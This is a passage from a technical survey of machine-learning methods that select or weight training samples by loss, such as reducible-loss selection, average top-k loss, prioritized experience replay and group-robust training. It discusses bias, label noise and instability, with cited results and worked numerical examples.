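The importance-sampling method, a variant of the one by Katharopoulos and Fleuret, draws images in proportion to their loss. Its error stayed much closer to that of ordinary training. Hu and colleagues think this is because the method rarely used importance sampling on the corrupted data. It does so only when it estimates a large enough reduction in variance, and that estimate depends on how far the draw probabilities are from equal. If 5 percent of the images account for nearly all the loss, each of them is drawn about 20 times as often as under uniform sampling, but if corruption spreads the loss over half of the images, each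 of those is drawn only twice as often and the estimated benefit is small. The speedups fit this explanation, since the method needed 1.7 times fewer backward passes on clean data but gave almost no speedup on corrupted data. The correction that normally keeps the average gradient unchanged can't be the reason, because Hu and colleagues tested a version without it.

Hu and colleagues also tried ranking images by the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p_k log p_k, which doesn't involve the label. In the ten-class example, correctly and wrongly labelled images have the same entropy, 0.545, so wrong labels make up a tenth of the selected images, as they do in the dataset. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, ranking by entropy used half as many backward passes as ordinary training and came within 1.2 times its error.

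Ranking by entropy did slightly worse than ranking by loss on Gaussian images, probably because the noise there is in the input. A model that can't recognise anything in an image gives all ten classes a similar probability, which puts the entropy close to its maximum of 2.30, so real images can't rank much higher. The loss on such an image is also about 2.30, but a real image that the model confidently misclassifies can have a higher loss. Mindermann and colleagues found a similar weakness in a more refined measure of uncertainty, which favours inputs on which different versions of a model disagree. When white noise made up 20 percent of their dataset, it also made up about 20 percent of the selected images.

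### Subtracting the irreducible part

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) introduces a score that estimates the reducible loss directly. The score is meant to identify the sample that would most improve predictions on a held-out set H, without training on each candidate.

Let D be the data the model has already learned from, y the label of the candidate and y_H the labels of the held-out set. The inputs are known throughout. The joint probability of y and y_H can be factored in either order:

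p(y | D) · p(y_H | D, y) = p(y_H | D) · p(y | D, y_H)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(y_H | D, y) − log p(y_H | D) = [−log p(y | D)] − [−log p(y | D, y_H)]

Training on a candidate sample reduces the loss on the held-out labels by the same amount that training on the held-out data would reduce the loss on the candidate. That amount is the candidate's current loss minus its loss under a model also trained on the held-out data.

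The equation is exact for a model that updates by Bayes' rule, which is impractical for neural networks. Mindermann and colleagues use ordinary SGD instead and replace the last term with the loss of a separate, usually smaller reference model trained only on H:

score = ℓ(current model) − ℓ(reference model)

These shortcuts change the ranking considerably. On a digit dataset, applying all of them reduced the rank correlation with the most faithful version the researchers could compute to 0.51.

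The ten-class example can also include a correctly labeled image that the model hasn't learned yet, where the model gives the true class a probability of only 0.2. The table shows the image's score with two reference models, one that gives the true class 0.9 and a weaker one that gives it 0.8.

| Image | Current loss | Score with the better reference | Score with the weaker reference |
|---|---|---|---|
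| Correct label, already learned | 0.11 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Wrong label | 4.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Correct label, not yet learned | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.39 |

With either reference, the unlearned image ranks first, although its loss is far lower than the wrong label's. But the last column shows that wrong labels get a positive score if the current model is more confident than the reference, and they rank first once no unlearned images are left.

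In the experiments, the program drew a large batch, typically of 320 images, and trained on the tenth with the highest scores. The final accuracies in percent were:

| Dataset | Random selection | Highest loss | Importance sampling by gradient length | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 89 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 85 | 28 | 84 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 55 | 61 |
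| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 50 | 4 | 48 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | 80 | 36 | 82 | 83 |
| CINIC-10, 10% label noise | 78 | 16 | 79 | 82 |
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 70 | 72 |

Clothing-1M contains about a million web photographs with unreliable labels. Selecting the highest-loss examples did badly there, and also on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 without any added noise. Keeping only the top tenth is evidently much riskier than keeping the top third, which is what Hu and colleagues did. Importance sampling, used here with its correction, stayed close to random selection because a wrongly labelled image that is drawn more often also gets a smaller step.

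Both terms of the score are necessary. In the 2021 experiments, selecting images with the lowest reference loss avoided most wrong labels but did no better than random selection, because it kept choosing images the model had already learned.

The reference model also has a high loss on outliers, which are unusual inputs with few similar examples in the held-out set. To test this, Mindermann and colleagues kept all the images of 20 CIFAR-100 classes but only 6 percent of those in the other 80. Selection by loss favoured the rare classes, while selection by reducible loss chose them somewhat less often than random selection did. Choosing them less often helps if future data have the same proportions, but Mindermann and colleagues warn that it could reduce training on minority groups.

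### The cost of a reference model

The reference model can take little compute. A small network with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model sped up training as much as a reference the size of the main model. On Clothing-1M, 40 training runs shared one reference model with only 62 percent accuracy.

Scoring adds computation to each step. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, scoring 320 images and training on 32 takes the equivalent of 416 forward passes, compared with 96 for training on 32 random images. On Clothing-1M, the method needed 18 times fewer steps than random selection, on average over five architectures. In one comparison, it reached random selection's best accuracy with 2.7 times less computation, including the training of the reference model. On clean CIFAR-10, it needed about half as many steps to reach 80 percent accuracy, but roughly twice the computation.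 Mindermann and colleagues counted steps because additional machines can score images in parallel, which isn't possible when a model adapts on a single device.

For a fixed dataset, the program computes each reference loss once and reuses it in every epoch. Language model training seldom repeats text, so each candidate needs a forward pass through both models. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023), which builds on reducible loss, gives the forward computation per step as C₁(B + b) + C₂B. Here B is the number of candidates, b is the number of selected texts, and C₁ and C₂ are the computation per text for the main and reference models.

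In an independent comparison of methods for training BERT, Kaddour and colleagues found no benefit from selecting samples by reducible loss. After 24 hours, the model trained this way scored 77.8 on GLUE, compared with 78.3 for ordinary training, and the method did not lower the loss on held-out text for any of three datasets. It did no better than ordinary training even when they ignored the extra time for scoring samples. This may be because a passage's loss is averaged over many masked words. Nearly every passage contains unpredictable words, so passages differ less in how learnable they are than correctly and wrongly labelled photographs do.

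### Estimating reducible loss in a stream

The reference model can learn from noisy held-out data, which is useful because an online learner usually has no clean held-out data. On Clothing-1M, the reference model learned from a tenth of the same unreliable labels. Random errors in its training data can't help it predict random errors elsewhere, but it can learn consistent ones. If annotators label every crow as a raven, the reference model will also predict "raven", and the mislabeled crows will score as worth learning.

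The reference model doesn't need extra data. Mindermann and colleagues split a training set in half, trained a small reference model on each half and used each model to score the other half. On CIFAR-10, the main model reached 90 percent accuracy in 47 epochs instead of 177.

In a stream, a program could reserve every tenth sample for training a small reference model. The reference needs separate samples because it would otherwise contain no information that the main model lacks. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) points out that the estimate of irreducible loss improves as the held-out set grows. The scores would therefore be poor at the start of the stream. They would also be poor after an abrupt change of subject, when both models have similarly high losses on everything.

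The program can also get an estimate by storing a high-loss sample, training on others for a while and then computing the loss again. If the loss has fallen, the other samples contained information that helped predict this one. By the symmetry of the equation above, this sample would also have helped predict them. If the loss hasn't fallen, the sample is either noise or the first of its kind. This method requires one more forward pass per stored sample and delays learning from it. Mindermann and colleagues worked with fixed datasets and did not test this method.

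A program can also replace loss with another signal. The ADAPT method in *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* gives each sample its own learning rate during language-model training, set by a similarity-based measure of quality.

### Keeping the low-loss samples

Methods for learning from unreliable labels mostly do the opposite and train on the samples with the lowest loss, because their labels are probably correct. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* that deep networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If most labels in each class are correct, the loss on correctly labelled samples therefore falls first, and for a while a low loss is a good sign of a correct label.

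A common version trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks its lowest-loss samples, and the other trains on them. The method keeps nearly all samples at first and gradually discards more, up to a fixed fraction that ideally matches the share of wrong labels.

Discarding high-loss samples can also remove valid ones. Suppose a set of 1,000 images contains 100 with wrong labels and a loss of 4.50, and 20 correctly labelled images of a rare kind with a loss of 1.61. If the program discards the 100 images with the highest loss, it removes exactly the mislabelled images. If it slightly overestimates the error rate and discards 120, it also removes every rare image. The network then never learns that kind of image, so its loss stays high and the program keeps discarding it.

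Xia and colleagues try to break this cycle by giving neglected samples another chance. Their score subtracts a bonus from a sample's average recent loss. In simplified form it is

score = average loss − c/√n

where n is how often the program has selected the sample and c is a constant. The program trains on the samples with the lowest scores, so a high-loss sample that it has rarely selected gets a few trials. If its loss then falls like that of other samples, its label was probably correct. If the loss barely moves, the label is probably wrong. The constant has to be small, since every trial of a wrong label does some harm.

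This remedy requires the program to see each sample many times, which a stream doesn't allow. Low-loss selection also has a more basic problem in online adaptation. It works when the model already knows the patterns and the exceptions are errors. But when a stream moves to a new subject, the new samples have a high loss because the model hasn't learned them yet. The rule would discard them and train on familiar samples, whose gradients are close to zero.

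### Three directions in language-model pretraining

Web text contains both passages worth learning and garbage, and some weighting methods raise a sample's weight when its loss is high while others lower it.

Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) give high-loss texts more weight, up to a limit, in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*. They rescale the losses to a range from −1 to 1 and call the result h. Their main rule, LinUpper, computes s = min(h + 1, 1) and gives each text a weight proportional to exp(s/r). The weight rises with loss until the middle of the range and then stays the same, so the highest losses get no more weight than moderately high ones. The parameter r is large at first, which makes the weights nearly equal, and shrinks during training.

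In the ten-class example with r = 1, LinUpper would give mislabeled samples 23 percent of the total weight. That is more than their 10 percent share of the data but far less than the 100 percent that selecting the top tenth gives them.

Sow and colleagues compared LinUpper with a rule that gives the most weight to moderate losses and one that favours both very low and very high losses. In a 300-million-parameter model, the average log perplexity over seven kinds of text was 3.13 with equal weights, 3.10 with LinUpper, 3.19 with the rule for moderate losses and 3.21 with the rule for extremes. LinUpper improved predictions on books and general web pages, where loss was highest, but raised log perplexity from 1.66 to 1.72 on program code, where loss was lowest. At 7 billion parameters, it raised the average score on 19 tests from 49.8 to 51.1 percent.

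The supporting theorem is really about reducible loss. For M samples with weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and never exceed 2/M, the bound on the remaining error contains the term

δ = Σ (1/M − wᵢ) · (fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θ*))

where fᵢ is the loss on sample i and θ* is the optimum. A lower δ gives a better bound, so the samples that should get more weight are those whose loss is furthest above its value at the optimum. The theorem assumes that a single setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every sample at once, which fails when near-identical inputs have different targets. The algorithm uses the raw loss, which ranks samples correctly only if their irreducible losses are similar. The cap limits the damage when they aren't.

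In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the loss-based weighting and tested it in instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and answers. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 42.9 percent with the weighting and 39.4 percent with ordinary training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.3 percent with the weighting and 31.9 percent without it. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the 31.9 percent baseline is suspiciously weak and probably exaggerates the gain.

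*Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that reverses which texts it favours during training. It scores each text by self-influence, the squared length of the text's gradient. Self-influence is even more sensitive to noise than loss is. In the ten-class example, the squared logit gradient of a wrongly labelled image is about 160 times that of a correctly labelled one. When Thakkar and colleagues jumbled the word order of texts in three languages, self-influence rose substantially.

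The method gives text with high self-influence more weight for the first 100,000 steps and less weight after that. Early in training, nearly everything is new to the model, so a large gradient usually means the text has something to teach it. Later, the model has learned most of the common patterns, and much of the text that still produces large gradients is garbled or out of place.

The evidence for switching is mixed. In a 200,000-step comparison with constant and reversed schedules, switching had the best result in three of six test settings. Ordinary training was best in one of the others, and lowering the weight of samples with high self-influence throughout training was best in two. Gains were larger with a bigger model, but they are hard to interpret because its baseline did worse than the smaller model's on several tests. The program applied each weight to a group of at least 128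 texts rather than to single samples, and training took 30 percent longer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, give high-loss text less weight from the end of the warm-up phase onwards. Their method, LARE, sets one weight for each domain, such as general knowledge or mathematics:

w ∝ 1/√ℓ

where ℓ is the domain's recent average loss. The weights average 1 over the whole mixture. The justification is a simple classification model in which a share of the labels is wrong. Near the optimum, the remaining loss is irreducible, and the random scatter of the gradients grows with √(d·ℓ), where d is the number of dimensions. A domain with four times the loss therefore has gradients that are twice as noisy, and halving its weight evens this out.

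Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. LARE weighted mathematics about 2.3 times as heavily as general knowledge, which implies that the loss on mathematics was about a fifth of the loss on general knowledge. After 30 billion tokens, accuracy rose from 27.7 to 39.8 percent on GSM8K and from 31.4 to 32.2 percent on MMLU. In a longer run that included program code, LARE improved scores on all five tests, by an average of 7.8 points. Most comparisons used a single run per setting, but gains of this size on mathematics are unlikely to be due to chance.

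These results are weaker evidence for the formula itself. A fixed weight of 2 for mathematics and 1 for general knowledge did about as well, scoring 38.6 percent on GSM8K and 32.3 percent on MMLU. Mathematics made up an eighth of the data, so much of the gain may come from giving a scarce subject more weight. If the scarce subject had had the higher loss, the same formula would have reduced its weight.

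The methods point in different directions partly because they compare different things. The average loss of a domain depends heavily on how predictable that kind of text is. A worked solution in mathematics follows from its question, while a web page can continue in many ways, and training cannot remove that difference. Averaging also hides which individual texts the model has yet to learn. Sow and colleagues compare single texts, so more of the difference in loss can come from what the model hasn't learned, although their results on code show that the kind of text still matters. Thakkar and colleagues switch direction because the balance between reducible and irreducible loss changes during training.

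After a model has trained on one subject for a long time, most of the remaining loss may be irreducible, so it makes sense to give high-loss samples less weight. If the stream then moves to a new subject, the loss rises because there is something new to learn, and the same rule slows the model down when it needs to adapt.

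## How selection biases what is learned

Giving some samples more weight changes how fast a model learns and can also change what it learns. Researchers call the second effect bias, but the word has two meanings, and one kind of bias can occur without the other.

### Two meanings of bias

A gradient estimate is statistically biased if its average over many draws differs from the gradient of the objective. Importance sampling with the correction 1/(N·qᵢ) is unbiased. Without the correction, the average update follows Σ qᵢgᵢ instead of the mean gradient, and the model moves towards the minimum of a different objective.

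In the everyday sense, a model is biased if it performs well on some of the data at the expense of the rest, and unbiased gradients can produce such a model. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds had water behind them. Ordinary training reached 97.3 percent accuracy overall but only 60.0 percent on the worst combination of bird and background. Favouring high-loss samples biases the gradient but may make the model fairer to such a group.

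A gradient is also unbiased only relative to a chosen objective. Suppose the goal is accuracy, so training should raise the probability p of the correct answer. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the usual loss −log p gives each sample 1/p times the weight that this goal would. That factor is 90 times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9. The standard loss for classifiers therefore already emphasises hard examples, and Osband uses this comparison to explain why deliberately biased selection can learn faster than unbiased selection.

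### What training minimises without the correction

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, prove that drawing samples unevenly has the same average gradient as drawing them evenly with a different loss function. If a program draws samples in proportion to their loss and leaves out the correction, the average update is proportional to

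Σ ℓᵢ ∇ℓᵢ = ∇ Σ ½ ℓᵢ²

The program therefore minimises the average squared loss, although each update uses the ordinary loss. A sample with a loss of 4 counts 16 times as much in this objective as a sample with a loss of 1.

The correction can't remove the bias from a rule that always skips low-loss samples, because it divides by the probability of drawing a sample, and that probability is zero for the skipped ones.

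### The average of the largest losses

Suppose a program always trains on the k samples with the highest losses out of N. Write ℓ₍₁₎ for the highest loss, ℓ₍₂₎ for the second highest and so on. The program then follows the gradient of

A_k = (1/k) · (ℓ₍₁₎ + … + ℓ₍k₎)

In finance, this quantity is called conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst k/N of cases. Samples enter and leave the top k as the parameters change, but two samples swap places only when their losses are equal, so the objective stays continuous, with kinks at the swaps.

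Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, rewrite the objective without any sorting:

A_k = min over λ of [ λ + (1/k) · Σ max(ℓᵢ − λ, 0) ]

This holds because, for any λ, the k largest losses add up to kλ plus their differences from λ. Replacing negative differences with zero and adding the positive differences of all other samples never lowers this total. If λ equals the k-th largest loss, neither step changes the total, so the minimum over λ is the sum of the k largest losses.

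In this form, only the part of each loss above λ counts. A fixed threshold, such as TLM's perplexity limit, keeps λ constant, while a rule that selects a fixed share of the samples lowers λ as the losses fall.

Setting k = N gives ordinary training, and k = 1 gives the maximum loss. For classification with two classes, Fan and colleagues prove how small k can safely be, assuming unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. Suppose the best possible classifier gets 10 percent of the labels wrong. With the hinge loss, which penalises answers that are wrong or too close to the boundary, training on more than the worst 20 percent of samples still leads to the best classifier, but training on less than the worst 10 percent does not. This fits the collapse of the image classifiers trained on the worst tenth of samples when 10 percent of all labels were wrong, although those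 classifiers had more than two classes.

Fan and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on eight small datasets, choosing k on validation data. With logistic loss, error fell from 20.5 to 16.8 percent on one dataset and from 14.3 to 11.7 percent on another, but did not change on a spam email dataset. Minimising the maximum loss did worse than ordinary training on all eight.

### Zeros and tens

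To see what this objective does to a model, suppose 90 percent of the samples have the value y = 0 and 10 percent have y = 10. The model has one parameter w, which is its prediction for every sample, and the loss is (w − y)².

| Share of samples trained on | w settles at | Loss on the zeros | Loss on the tens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Worst half | 2 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
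| Worst third | 3 | 9 | 49 | 13 |
| Worst quarter | 4 | 16 | 36 | 18 |
| Worst fifth | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose a model learns a single number, w, by minimizing squared error on data that is 90% zeros and 10% tens. Ordinary training settles at the mean, which is 1. Training only on the fifth of the examples with the highest loss moves w to 5. While w is below 5, the tens have the highest loss, so the selected fifth contains all of them and an equal number of zeros, and the mean of those examples is 5. Selecting a smaller share doesn't move w any further, because above 5 the zeros have the higher loss and training on them lowers w again.

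Importance sampling with the correction would still settle at 1, however often it drew the tens. Without the correction, sampling in proportion to loss would settle at about 3.2.

Whether 5 is a better answer than 1 depends on whether the tens are valid data or errors, and the training losses are the same in both cases. If the tens are valid and make up a share p of later data, the average loss on that data is 1 + 80p after ordinary training and 25 after training on the worst fifth. Training on the worst fifth is better only if p exceeds 30 percent, or if large errors do so much harm that the highest loss matters more than the average. If the tens are typing errors and the true value is always 0, training on the worst fifth raises the squared error from 1 to 25.

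The conflict arises because the model has to predict the same number for both groups. If the input showed which group a sample belonged to, a model with two parameters could predict 0 for one group and 10 for the other, and both training methods would reach a loss of zero.

### Selecting within a batch

Ranking a whole dataset before every update would take too much compute, so programs usually rank a batch. Kawaguchi and Lu (2019), in *Ordered SGD*, analyse a method that draws s samples at random and trains on the q with the highest losses. They prove that its average update is the gradient of

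(1/q) · Σ γⱼ ℓ₍ⱼ₎

where γⱼ is the probability that the j-th worst sample enters the batch with fewer than q worse ones. This is a blurred version of the top-k objective. If a program takes the worst of every 4 samples, a sample with the median loss has a 12.5 percent chance of selection once it is in the batch. If it takes the worst 16 of 64, which is also a quarter, the chance is about 1 in 50,000. With zeros and tens, taking the worst of every four settles at 3.4, compared with 4 for the exact worst quarter.

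The same analysis applies to Selective-Backprop. With β = 2, it selects a sample with probability u², where u is the fraction of recent losses below the sample's own. This is also the probability that the sample has a higher loss than two others drawn at random. If recent losses represent the data, the method therefore minimises the expected highest loss among three random samples.

Both results require random draws, which a stream doesn't provide. If all the zeros arrive first and the tens later, each batch contains only zeros or only tens, so selecting the highest-loss quarter of every batch favours neither value.

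Kawaguchi and Lu also prove that Ordered SGD converges to the minimum of its own objective if the losses are convex. For some non-convex models, it approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but this result excludes networks with ReLU, a common activation function. In experiments, the method had a lower average test error than ordinary training in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, with ten runs each. With data augmentation, the error fell from 8.1 to 7.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0 to 28.3 percent on CIFAR-100.

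Ordered SGD's schedule may explain why it improved accuracy when top-tenth selection failed on clean CIFAR-100 images. It started by training on every image, then halved the share when training accuracy reached 80, 90, 95 and 99.5 percent, ending with 4 images out of 64. The benefit was mostly in accuracy, since an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 46.4 seconds instead of 48.2.

### Minimising the maximum loss

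*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) gives a theoretical argument for the extreme case, k = 1, when data mix typical and rare cases. A face detector may learn from typical images that faces are round and have eyes, and only a rare image, such as a watermelon with two dark spots, shows that these features aren't enough. If one case in a thousand is rare, a classifier with an average error of 0.1 percent could be wrong on every rare case.

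Suppose rare cases make up a share r of the data and the classifier should have an error of at most ε on both kinds. A simple argument says this takes about V/(r·ε) samples, where V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that, apart from logarithmic factors,

V/ε + V′/(r·c)

samples are enough. V′ is the flexibility that remains after excluding classifiers that fail on typical cases. The number c is the smallest error on rare cases among the remaining classifiers that don't meet the target. If c is 1/8 and ε is 1 percent, the term for rare cases shrinks by a factor of at least 12.5. A few rare samples then suffice, provided that the model gets all or nearly all of them right.

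One algorithm draws half of its samples uniformly and the other half with probabilities that increase for a sample each time it has a loss. In a face-detection experiment, it made no training errors after 30 epochs and had a test error of 0.14 percent. Ordinary SGD had a test error of 0.35 percent after 14,000 epochs.

The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters predicts every training sample correctly. To satisfy this assumption, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler first trained a network, then removed the images it misclassified from both the training and test data. The experiment therefore shows how well the method works without outliers.

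When training minimizes the maximum loss, a single outlier can make the result meaningless. One remedy is to train on a random subset small enough to contain no outliers but large enough to include rare cases. In one numerical example, this works if valid rare samples outnumber outliers by about 4,600 to 1. Another remedy is to let the algorithm ignore a limited number of samples.

### Restoring the correction gradually

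Some methods favour high-loss samples early in training and remove the bias later. In reinforcement learning, a program can store an agent's experience and train on it repeatedly, so a sample from the stream gets more than one chance. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, used this for agents that learn to play video games. The memory holds the last million steps of play. For each step, the error δ is the difference between the future reward the agent predicted and a newer estimate that includes the reward it then received. The program draws step i with probability

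P(i) = |δᵢ|^α / Σ |δⱼ|^α

and multiplies its update by

wᵢ = (1/(N · P(i)))^β

A tiny constant added to each error keeps every sampling probability above zero. The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favours large errors, and β sets the strength of the bias correction, from none at 0 to full at 1. In one version, α stayed at 0.6 and β rose steadily from 0.4 to 1 by the end of training. Schaul and colleagues reason that a small bias matters little early on, when the agent's behaviour and targets keep changing anyway, but matters near the end, when the estimates settle.

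Fujimoto and colleagues show that, with a squared-error loss, this method minimises the average of |δ| raised to the power 2 + α − αβ. The power falls from 2.36 to 2 over this schedule, so the best prediction for the zeros and tens would move from about 1.7 back to 1. Schaul's agents instead used a loss that grows only linearly for large errors. The power for those errors then lies between 1 and 2, so outliers have less influence than in ordinary squared-error training. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that this difference in loss explains why prioritised replay did badly in robot-control methods that use squared error.

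This version raised the median score over 57 games from 111 percent of human level with uniform draws to 128 percent, and learning was about twice as fast. In a few games, Schaul and colleagues also compared full correction from the start with no correction. Full correction slowed early learning but made the agent less likely to settle too soon on a poor solution.

"Prioritized Experience Replay" also tested a case where the bias is useful. The experiment removed 99 percent of the training images for five of the ten digits in MNIST but kept the test set balanced. Prioritised sampling without correction beat uniform sampling and came close to the performance of a network trained with 100 times the weight on the rare digits. The uncorrected method was not told which digits were rare, but it sampled them more often because their losses stayed high for longer.

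*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same two formulas for language models. A model that adapts to an open-ended stream can't follow the original schedule directly, because the stream has no final step at which β should reach 1.

### Why weights fade over many passes

The effect of weighting can disappear with enough training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the share of images given each label had no clear relationship to the weights.

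A network that can fit every training image doesn't have to compromise between them. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the logit of the correct class exceeds that of the other. For a well-fitted image, the loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying it by 256 gives

256 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5))

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the image's margin by 5.5. Since the loss never quite reaches zero, training keeps increasing the margins. A shift of 5.5 is large when margins are around 5 and negligible when they are around 500. For linear models, earlier theory shows that the boundary ends up depending only on where the training points lie, regardless of their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extend the theory to deep networks.

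L2 regularisation limits parameter growth by penalising large values, and it restored some of the importance weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Flipping 5 percent of the labels made little difference because the network memorised the wrong labels.

In a single pass over a stream, weights should have a lasting effect, because the model usually stops learning from a sample long before it fits it perfectly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to stabilise, while normal fine-tuning lasts three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) likewise notes that weights still affect generalisation if training ends after finitely many steps. Weights should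 also have a lasting effect in next-token prediction, because the same words can have several valid continuations. Even a perfect model has to divide its probability among them, and weights change that division.

Skipping samples may have a more lasting effect than weighting them. Byrd and Lipton also removed some images of one class, and the networks still favoured the larger class after long training, even when weights compensated for the imbalance. This is especially concerning in a stream, where skipped samples seldom return.

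### Preparing for a different mix of data

The best general argument for emphasising high losses is that future data may not have the same mix as past data. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the parameters that do best under the worst mix from some allowed set:

min over θ of max over q of Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Suppose the weights qᵢ add up to 1 and none may exceed 1/k. The weighted loss is largest when each of the k highest losses has weight 1/k, which gives the top-k objective again. Training on the worst fifth thus prepares a model for data in which any kind of sample may become up to five times as common. In the earlier example, the tens could grow from 10 to 50 percent of the data, and the best prediction for that mix is 5.

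This is a sensible goal for a model whose data stream may change subject, but the allowed mixes include implausible ones, such as data with five times as many label errors. Sagawa and colleagues avoid many of these by defining groups in advance and minimising the average loss of the worst group. This helps because a few scattered label errors hardly change a group's average loss, whereas selection by individual loss would pick them first.

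They tested this on the bird photographs, on celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that a BERT model classifies by whether one sentence follows from the other. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

| Data and training | Average, ordinary | Average, worst-group training | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
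| Birds, to convergence | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Birds, stopped early | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Portraits, to convergence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Portraits, stopped early | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs, to convergence | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Sentence pairs, stopped early | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When training ran to convergence, emphasising the worst group helped on the birds but hardly or not at all on the other two datasets. The networks already fitted nearly every training sample in every group, so there was little loss left to emphasise. Stopping early made the choice of objective matter, which is consistent with the effect of weights fading during training. A strong L2 penalty also worked for the image models, but not for BERT. Compared with ordinary training to convergence, worst-group training with early stopping modestly lowered average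 accuracy, by 4.1 points on the birds, 3.0 on the portraits and 1.1 on the sentence pairs, but gave much better results on the worst groups.

One pass over a stream resembles early stopping, so these results suggest that emphasising a neglected group could work online. The main obstacle is that streams rarely come with the group labels that Sagawa and colleagues had for each training sample. Grouping samples also doesn't solve the problem of irreducible loss. If one group consists largely of unpredictable text, its loss stays the highest and it dominates training, even if the model can learn little from it.

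Recent theory addresses noise of this kind, though only for very small models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a single artificial neuron with known groups and arbitrary label errors. The squared distance between the learned weights and the best ones is at most a constant times the best neuron's loss on its own worst group, plus a small term, so the guarantee is weak if that group is very noisy. Cao and colleagues report that an update rule based on their algorithm "shows promise" in language-model pretraining, but the proof doesn't cover models of that size.

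## Instability when updates change the next selection

Even when the objective is acceptable, training may never converge. A large sample weight can make an update overshoot the minimum. Each update also changes the scores used to select the next training samples.

### How a weight changes the step size

Multiplying a sample's gradient by a weight has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it. Take a model with one parameter θ and the loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as θ moves. The gradient is hθ, so a step with learning rate η and weight w gives

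θ(new) = θ − ηwhθ = (1 − ηwh) · θ

The parameter approaches the minimum at 0 only if the factor 1 − ηwh lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηwh < 2. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 10, the limit is a weight of 4:

| Weight | Factor per step | θ after five steps from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −7.6 |

The instability is worse if the weight rises with the loss. With a constant weight of 5, the loss in this example goes from 5 to 11, 25 and 57 in three steps. If the weight equals the current loss, the loss goes from 5 to 11, 241 and 3.4 million, because each overshoot raises the weight of the next step. Training with this loss-based weight converges if the loss starts below 4.

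A single heavily weighted step does little lasting harm. A step with a weight of 10 multiplies the distance to the minimum by 4, and two ordinary steps undo that. Three such steps in a row multiply the distance by 64. Hard samples tend to arrive in runs when a stream changes subject, so an online model is more likely to take several of these steps in a row than a model trained on shuffled data.

The logit gradient of a classifier never exceeds √2 in length, which prevents the explosive growth seen in the quadratic example, although a long step can still ruin the model. The quadratic is exact for a squared-error memory like the one in Titans if the memory is a single matrix. Ignoring momentum and fading, one write for a key k multiplies the prediction error by 1 − 2η‖k‖², so η‖k‖² has to stay below 1 for the error to shrink.

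Nobody knows the curvature of a large language model in advance, and it differs between layers. Xu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model collapsed on its second step at a fixed learning rate. They found that adaptation to a single prompt works best with a large first step and much smaller later ones. The network that sets their learning rates outputs a number *a* for each layer and step. If *a* is positive, the multiplier is 1 + a + a²/2 rather than eᵃ, so an output of 5 multiplies the learning rate by 18.5 instead of 148. They also allow for a hard upper limit.

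### Clipping, normalising and capping

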